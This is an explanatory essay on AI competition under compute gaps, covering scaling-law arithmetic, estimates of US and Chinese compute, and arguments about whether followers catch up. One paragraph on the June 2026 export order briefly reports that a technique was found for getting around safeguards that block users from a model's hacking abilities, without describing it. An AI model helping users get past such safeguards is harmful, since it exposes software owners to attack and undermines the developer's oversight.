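# Competing at the AI frontier with less compute, and what it is worth to be first

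## What compute buys and who has it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given date. Most have come from a few American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these companies also have more compute than almost anyone else. Compute means either the amount of calculation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers), or the chips that can perform it.

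Other developers have roughly a tenth as much compute, or less. Many are Chinese, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and many publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They have still stayed close to the leaders. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months. The researcher Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's best models trail by "several months or more". Whether a tenfold shortage of compute should have left them further behind depends on what the extra compute achieves.

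### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text and code through the model. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

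Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. The developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker (such as a suite of software tests or the known answer to a mathematics problem) scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI used this method to produce o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute because the model has to generate all the attempts, including the failures, before it can learn from them.

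Running a finished model for its users, called inference, takes compute for every answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the inputs to AI development, is the source of much of the public evidence on compute. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving about a billion users. Besides training the models they release, developers use R&D compute to test new methods on small models, generate artificial training data and start training runs that they abandon when something goes wrong. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models.

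A shortage of chips limits some activities much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that a million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so a developer with a tenth as many could still support several. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that restrictions on chip sales do more to hold back a country's whole AI ecosystem than to stop any single training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that developers with less compute have less room to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users.

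### Size and compute are different things

A simple rule connects a model's size to the cost of pre-training it. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The rule leaves out post-training and slightly undercounts the compute needed for long passages of text. It is still close enough that researchers use it to estimate the compute used to train models whose developers publish only N and D.

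Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which changes how to count N in the formula. The designer splits much of the model into blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. N should include only the active parameters, meaning those used on a given token, although the chips must hold all the model's parameters, known as its total parameters, in memory.

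A larger model can take much less compute to train than a smaller one, as two published models from 2024 show. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's model is two-thirds larger than Meta's and took less than a tenth of the compute. The claim that the frontier requires "one very large model" could therefore mean a model that takes a lot of storage or one that takes a lot of compute to train.

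### What a tenfold cut does to a model's error

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call a formula of this kind, which predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute, a scaling law. This one usually goes by the name Chinchilla, after the model that the team built to test it:

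L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen before. The constant 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms make up the reducible error, one from having too few parameters and the other from having too little data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times its size and used about the same compute, because DeepMind had trained Gopher on too little text for its size.

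With a fixed compute budget, a developer who adds parameters must train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C / 6N into the formula and minimising the error gives the best split, at which 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. The ratio of the two terms is therefore the same at any budget, and both are proportional to C^−0.154, where the exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28). A follower that has a tenth of the compute and splits it equally well ends up with 10^0.154, or about 1.42, times as much reducible error.

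Hoffmann and colleagues' constants turned out to be somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper, found that the published formula fitted them poorly, and estimated it again. Their floor is 1.82, their size term is 482 / N^0.348 and their data term is 2,085 / D^0.366. The exponent on compute becomes 0.178, and a tenfold cut raises the reducible error by about 51 percent. Here is what the two fits give for budgets of 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP:

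| Fit and budget | Best size (parameters) | Best data (tokens) | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10²⁵ FLOP | 117 billion | 14.3 trillion | 0.155 | 1.85 |
| Original, 10²⁴ FLOP | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 0.221 | 1.91 |
| Corrected, 10²⁵ FLOP | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.91 |
| Corrected, 10²⁴ FLOP | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.96 |

The corrected fit makes the penalty larger in proportion but smaller in absolute terms (0.048 against 0.066), since its higher floor leaves less error to remove. Total error rises by less than 4 percent on either fit. Both calculations extrapolate to budgets far beyond the experiments behind them, and both assume that leader and follower use equally good methods and data. The result depends heavily on that last assumption, because a follower whose methods needed only a tenth of the compute to reach a given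 error would, on this arithmetic, lose nothing.

It is hard to say how much worse the smaller model would be at actual work, because the error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. The few that decide whether a proof holds or a program runs barely affect the average. Long tasks also magnify small differences. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's model fails at 1 step in 100 and the follower's at 1.4 in 100. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a question that takes a single step, but on a job of 100 steps that must all succeed, the leader's model would finish 37 percent of the time and the follower's 24 percent.

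Post-training further weakens the link between compute and ability, since it can add a great deal of ability that the pre-training formula doesn't account for. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's flagship, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 once experiments are included, so the example is evidence against needing an ever-larger final run, but not against needing a large R&D budget. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, apparently with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative because OpenAI has not published the model's size.

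### The compute gap at the end of 2026

To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts each fleet into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI estimates their fleets from electrical power, spending and what it knows of large data centres. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The central estimates for the other large American developers at that date are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's true figure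 could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI has not yet covered Chinese developers in the same way, so estimates of the compute ratio between the two countries use other methods. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected a ratio of about 10 to 1 between the five largest developers on each side at the end of 2026, and nearer 8 to 1 between the two countries as a whole. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the national ratio at about 9 to 1. Wang's figure is "roughly seven times".

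| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Compute of the five largest developers in each country | about 10 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | National compute | nearer 8 to 1 |
| Parrack | National compute | about 9 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading US developer and a Chinese counterpart | about 3.5 to 1 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | National compute capacity | roughly 7 to 1 |
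| Epoch AI | Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined | over 10 to 1 |

Epoch AI's counts for the end of 2025 allow a rough check on the national figures. Chipmakers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The five American companies alone therefore owned about seven times as much compute as China.

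The smuggling estimate alone, though, ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. With the rest of China's stock held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere between about 5:1 and 9:1. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which a count by owner misses. With this much uncertainty, the differences between ratios of 7, 8 and 9 to 1 mean little.

National totals are only a rough guide to what one developer can do. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to serve cloud customers or to select posts and advertisements for social media users. Parrack's figure of 3.5 to 1 for one pair of developers is probably more relevant to competition between companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's 10 to 1. OpenAI had a little over a quarter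 of the five American developers' combined compute at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, and the five largest Chinese developers together have a tenth of the American total, then a Chinese company with 1/3.5 of OpenAI's compute would have about four-fifths of the Chinese total. Either Chinese compute is very concentrated or the two estimates define a developer's compute differently.

The comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu measures spending. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, the Chinese figures come from documents that both companies filed before listing their shares, and Anthropic's come from press reports. Epoch AI inferred Anthropic's total expenses of $9.7 billion from a projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, then used further reporting to separate out compute. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More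 Than Talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces the data, notes that they cover all of 2025 for Anthropic but only three quarters for MiniMax and half a year for Zhipu. The raw totals therefore exaggerate the difference in yearly spending. A dollar may also buy different amounts of compute in the two countries.

MiniMax and Zhipu are small companies even by Chinese standards. Chan's testimony compares larger ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft's spending that year was about 4.5 times Alibaba's planned yearly average, which is much closer to Parrack's figure for a single pair. A tenfold gap fairly describes the position of a Chinese start-up, but it is probably too pessimistic for China's largest technology companies.

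The gap may be growing. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that it had not changed much over the years, but expected American data centre construction and US limits on chip exports to widen it in the short run. In November Wang wrote that it "continues to widen". American spending has climbed fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, about as much as all its expenses in 2025, and finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. MiniMax and Zhipu would have to quadruple their spending each year to keep the ratio constant.

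### Three questions in dispute

Few people in this debate deny that the compute gap is large. They disagree about how much it matters because they answer three questions differently.

The scaling law is only a partial guide to whether the largest compute budget is necessary. It predicts how much higher a model's loss will be with less compute, but only if developers use equally good methods, and loss translates poorly into ability.

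A developer that arrives second may need less compute than the leader did. It knows which ideas worked, so it may be able to skip many of the leader's experiments. It could also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation.

A few months' lead at the AI frontier could bring a company customers, revenue and AI systems that speed up its next round of research. But the lead may not last, and the company could have spent heavily on discoveries that everyone else soon shares.

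## The view that the largest compute budget decides

The belief that compute counts for more than clever design goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In computer chess, for example, most researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled until a method that could use far more compute overtook the earlier approach. Sutton argues that this happens because compute keeps getting cheaper,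 so researchers who design for the amount they have today will soon have more than their methods were designed to use.

Sutton was writing about methods, though, and did not address which developer would win. Cheaper compute is available to everyone, and a small company that picks a scalable method is following the bitter lesson as much as Google is. The claim that the largest budget decides also assumes that rivals at any given moment use much the same methods and differ in how much compute they have.

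### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Epoch AI defends that extra step in an April 2026 essay. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can try to invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI considers whether each approach helps the follower much more than it helps the leader. If both gain equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

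Followers have no clear advantage in invention. A shortage of compute may push a small developer towards risky ideas that a leader would hesitate to try on an enormous training run, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with some good ones. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some advances, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), save proportionally more compute in larger runs. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

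Leaders copy their rivals too, by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI thinks the only form of copying that clearly favours followers is training on a stronger model's outputs, and guesses that this narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The essay concludes that followers "probably" cannot make up the whole difference, but it does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

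In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the leaders won't use better methods to save money while others catch up. He reasoned that a more capable model is worth so much that efficiency gains lead companies to "spend more, not less" on training. Amodei was arguing for keeping chips from China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But his prediction has held up well, as the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's own compute spending shows.

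Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the argument into a simple formal model. A developer invests i dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given budget also buys a better model than before. This is the performance effect, and it benefits every developer, including the largest investor.

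Amodei's essay has some convenient made-up numbers for trying this out. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Suppose that each further factor of ten adds another 20 points, that three developers keep their budgets fixed, and that efficiency improves tenfold at a time:

| Training budget | At the start | After a 10-fold gain | After a 100-fold gain | After a 1,000-fold gain |
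|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| $10 million | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| $1 million | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The price of a 60 percent model falls from $100 million to $10 million and then to $1 million, but by the time the middle developer can afford one, the leader is at 80 percent. Pilz and colleagues infer that new capabilities will usually appear first in the models of the largest investors, who may have a monopoly on them until efficiency improves again.

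The last column shows the main exception. Once the leader's model solves every task, it cannot improve further, and the others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits reached this ceiling in the early 2000s, at over 99 percent accuracy. Each ceiling applies to only one task, so a follower could catch up at transcribing speech while falling behind in mathematical research.

Two other complications in the paper help the leader. In a winner-takes-all market, a former leader can keep its customers after rivals match its model, perhaps because it has built the model into software they already use. In zero-sum competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can take most of the reward. The paper also assumes that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time and that nobody can use anyone else's models. In reality, leaders keep some of their methods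 secret, which widens the gap, and followers can download open-weight models, which narrows it. Heim and Pilz concede in a plain-language summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

When compute and efficiency are both growing quickly, even a large compute gap amounts to a short delay. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would take 20 months to reach the leader's present level, because 4 to the power 1.66 is 10. A follower that also quadrupled its compute every year would increase its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) sixteenfold a year and would need only 10 months. For the gap of 3.5 to 1 that Parrack estimates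 between one American company and a Chinese counterpart, the same calculation gives a little over 5 months. Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead falls between the 5-month and 10-month results. The growth rates are rough, and few followers may be quadrupling their compute, but the calculation explains much of why followers are so close.

Statistical evidence also supports the view that compute drives the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from training compute, from methods the whole field shared, from the developer's own methods and from the particular model. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. They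 estimate that, after correcting for lucky guesses, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a typical model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Among the major developers' larger models, the same increase would raise a score of 50 percent to only about 61 percent.

This supports the view less than it first appears to. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, so it was bound to outweigh most other influences. A tenfold difference in compute is much smaller than the variation in how well developers use their chips. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. They also had to rely on outside estimates of many closed models' compute, and they left out reasoning models. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, progress at the frontier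 depended somewhat less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

### What a place at the frontier would cost

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which gave other countries a reason to ask what it would take to build a frontier model of their own. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its powers over exports. Less powerful models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

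Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5's users from reaching the hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

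Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worked out a price while the models were still off. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, imagines a coalition of "middle powers", most likely the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join. He estimates that it would have to spend about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
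|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips (the Nvidia generation after the H100), installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy price relief, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they would give up by leaving American companies | 65 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers to use until the data centres open | 25 |
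| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |

The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, about three times the capacity that OpenAI reported at the end of 2025. Leicht reached these figures by assuming that the coalition would need about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled. The coalition would serve fewer customers than an American company but might do more research. He cautions that his numbers "might be off by a lot" and trusts only their order of magnitude. He told Tom Reed (2026) in an interview that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

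Leicht considers several cheaper plans and rejects them all. A country could bet on a new technical approach, but he thinks such bets are unlikely to succeed, and that if a better approach exists, a developer with a lot of compute will probably find it first. He also rejects the idea that the coalition could copy the Chinese models known for their low cost. The few million dollars usually quoted for them cover only a final training run, not the experiments behind it or the coding agents that a modern laboratory runs all day to speed up its research. Post-training has also become much more expensive since 2025.

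He most strongly criticizes the idea of a "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the frontier at moderate cost. He argues that if the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower cannot study them or train on their outputs, and will fall further behind just when its country needs it. Importing the models is cheaper than building worse ones if access stays open.

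The Fable 5 episode doesn't fit either half of this argument very well. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers abroad could still use Anthropic's older models. A government that expects such interruptions might reasonably want a domestic model six months behind the frontier as insurance, at a small fraction of $500 billion. Leicht accepts that followers have some uses like this, but doesn't think they would protect a country from a lasting American monopoly. His estimate also assumes the compute view, since he priced the equivalent of what a leading American developer will have, so it can't show whether less would be enough. Leicht doubts that the project will happen. It would depend on American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell, and he knows of no treasury that would happily pay its share.

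### Big budgets that did not buy the lead

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI count against the view that compute decides, because both have a great deal of it and neither has taken the lead. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that xAI, renamed SpaceXAI after it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, had about half as much. SpaceXAI's Colossus campus in Memphis has since grown to 670,000 AI chips of various kinds. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the campus cost $48.7 billion.

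xAI now rents much of it to its rivals. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for most of Colossus 1, the older data centre. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, blames slow connections to the company's other data centres and chips that did not match. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), a report from a Chinese business news site, gives a fuller account of what went wrong. The mixture of chips made it so hard to train xAI's Grok models at Colossus 1 that engineers moved the work to a newer site. Eight co-founders left, somebody deleted important training data by mistake, and the pre-training team shrank in a year from more than 20 people to fewer than five. Google has signed up as well, at $920 million a month from October 2026. By November, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute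 to Anthropic and Google*, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to the two companies.

Less is public about what went wrong at Meta. Epoch AI mentions that the company hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Lab and reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, its planned open-weight flagship, for a closed model. In June 2026, Leicht described the lab as still "embattled by internal melodrama".

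People who hold the compute view can fairly reply that they never thought chips were enough. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that training on a large amount of compute is a difficult engineering problem and that having the compute "does not guarantee a powerful AI model". Epoch AI likewise judged that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Besides, neither company had the largest budget, and the three companies with the strongest models all had more. But compute did not decide the order within that group. Anthropic was third in compute, yet six months later Leicht called Fable 5 the leading frontier model.

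The companies with the best models were willing to pay billions to rent more chips, which could also be read as support for the view. But Anthropic's most visible shortage was in serving its customers. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) describes how Anthropic had to ration use at busy hours before the xAI deal. A good model had brought in more users than its chips could handle, along with the revenue to rent more. Part of the match between compute and capability therefore arises because successful models bring in money for compute, and we can't tell how large that part is from the compute totals alone.

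This leaves the more modest view that a developer needs an enormous amount of compute to compete for the lead, and a good team to win it. For Leicht's coalition, the $65 billion for staff is therefore as important as the $300 billion for chips. xAI could not keep the people who knew how to train a model, even though it had the money and the chips and did not have to keep a dozen governments in agreement.

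## The view that followers catch up and leading does not pay

A company can accept that taking the lead requires enormous compute and still decide not to try, because the leader pays for discoveries that followers can then copy for less.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calls this a "winner's curse". In remarks quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth*, he predicted that a fairly capable open model would always exist, so a company that had done all the hard work would be "one copy away" from seeing it become a commodity. Windows Central reports that he made an exception for a single dominant model that everyone used and that learned continuously from all their data, which would settle the contest. Microsoft sells software that runs on other companies' models, so it would benefit if models were cheap and interchangeable, though it also pays to develop its own.

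The technology analyst Benedict Evans likewise told a conference in 2025 that models were becoming commodities, but added that the leading developers had one lasting advantage, access to huge amounts of capital (Fortune, 2025). This is a substantial concession to the compute view, since a follower without the capital can't enter the market.

### The "no moat" memo

Investors use the word "moat" for a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits. According to Fortune (2023), Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo in early April 2023 arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. The leaked text appeared a month later in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), with a note that the publishers disagreed with it.

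Sernau's evidence came from a few weeks of work by outsiders. In March someone leaked the parameters of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. By mid-April volunteers and university groups had trained it to follow instructions, compressed it to run on a laptop and adapted it to handle images. Many used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains an add-on up to several thousand times smaller than a full update. An add-on cost about $100 and usually took less than a day to train. People comparing Koala, one of these cheap models, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

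Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that giant models were slowing Google down because it couldn't improve them as quickly as outsiders improved small ones. He also thought secrecy would not help, because Google's researchers kept leaving for its rivals.

The prediction about catching up has proved much more accurate than the other two. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that, in each new era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first leading closed model. But the open model that overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper's first closed model, had 405 billion parameters and came from Meta, which owned far more chips than any group of volunteers. Customers have also paid huge sums for restricted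 models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit the software Anthropic has built around the model and warn that developers can train for public tests.

### The meek-models argument

Three researchers at MIT gave the view a mathematical form. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. They start from a scaling law in which error depends only on compute:

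L(C) = A × C^−α + L₀, with A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7.

Hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year (g_h), and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much (g_a). Both developers get these gains. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.57 a year (g_i). If both start with the same compute C₀, the difference between their errors after t years is

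gap(t) = A × [(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^−α − A × [(g_a g_h g_i)^t C₀]^−α.

The gap starts at zero and widens as the leader spends more. It then narrows, because both models are approaching the floor L₀ and the leader has less and less error left to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which the gap is widest:

t* = ln[ln(g_a g_h g_i) / ln(g_a g_h)] / (α ln g_i).

Suppose that both developers start with $1,000, which Gundlach and colleagues take to buy about 10²⁰ FLOP. The formulas then give:

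| Year | Leader's spending relative to the follower's | Follower's reducible error | Leader's reducible error | Gap | Follower's error divided by leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 (widest gap) | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

In the tenth year the leader spends about $340 million on a model and the follower still spends $1,000. Their total errors are 1.71 and 1.80, a difference of about 5 percent. The last row is only a mathematical limit, since the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on one model. If the leader's spending grew more slowly, the gap would be even smaller, so the convergence doesn't depend on spending that much.

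The timing is much less certain than the shape of the curve. With the smaller exponent of 0.057 from an earlier scaling law, the gap would take roughly a decade to peak. Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models' scores on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

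The result for prices is what they expected, because running a model gets cheaper even faster than training one. They estimate that a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. A well-trained model nine times larger takes about 81 times as much compute to train, while the leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user can soon afford to run the best model available. This helps customers, but it doesn't help another developer build such a model.

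### When a small gap still matters

This argument assumes that a small gap in error matters little in practice. Gundlach and colleagues defend the assumption with test scores, which rise along an S-shaped curve and flatten near the top. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For 95 percent confidence, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap. In their worked example, that is 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 in year ten and 220 in year twenty. They take this increase as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, and by year twenty the leader has spent more than the world produces in a year.

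A year later the same three researchers and two colleagues showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure P "meek" if the gap eventually disappears, whatever the two growth rates b > a > 1:

lim (t → ∞) [P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)] = 0.

A measure of performance is "mighty" if the gap between leader and followers persists, and "meek" if the gap closes. Any measure with a maximum, such as a score out of 100, is meek. A measure with no maximum, if it grows fairly regularly, is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly, since raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP only raises log log C from 4.05 to 4.75.

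The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader doubles this length every seven months. With slightly updated growth rates, a follower on a fixed budget moves along the same path at about 0.55 times the leader's speed. Their constants give this stylised projection, which starts from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023:

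| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Leader's success on a 4-hour task | Follower's success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

Between years five and ten, the follower nearly catches up on four-hour tasks, but the leader's advantage in task length grows from about 15-fold to about 200-fold, and the follower goes from a little over two years behind to four and a half. In the earlier table, the gap in error also shrinks after its peak while the ratio between the two errors keeps rising. If a model's mistakes per step are proportional to its reducible error, that ratio determines how much longer a job the leader can finish than the follower.

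The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours needs it to be accurate only over those hours, and accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so followers can catch up. The leader's advantage will remain noticeable to a programmer who wants to hand over longer and longer jobs. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion but would still lose to a stronger engine.

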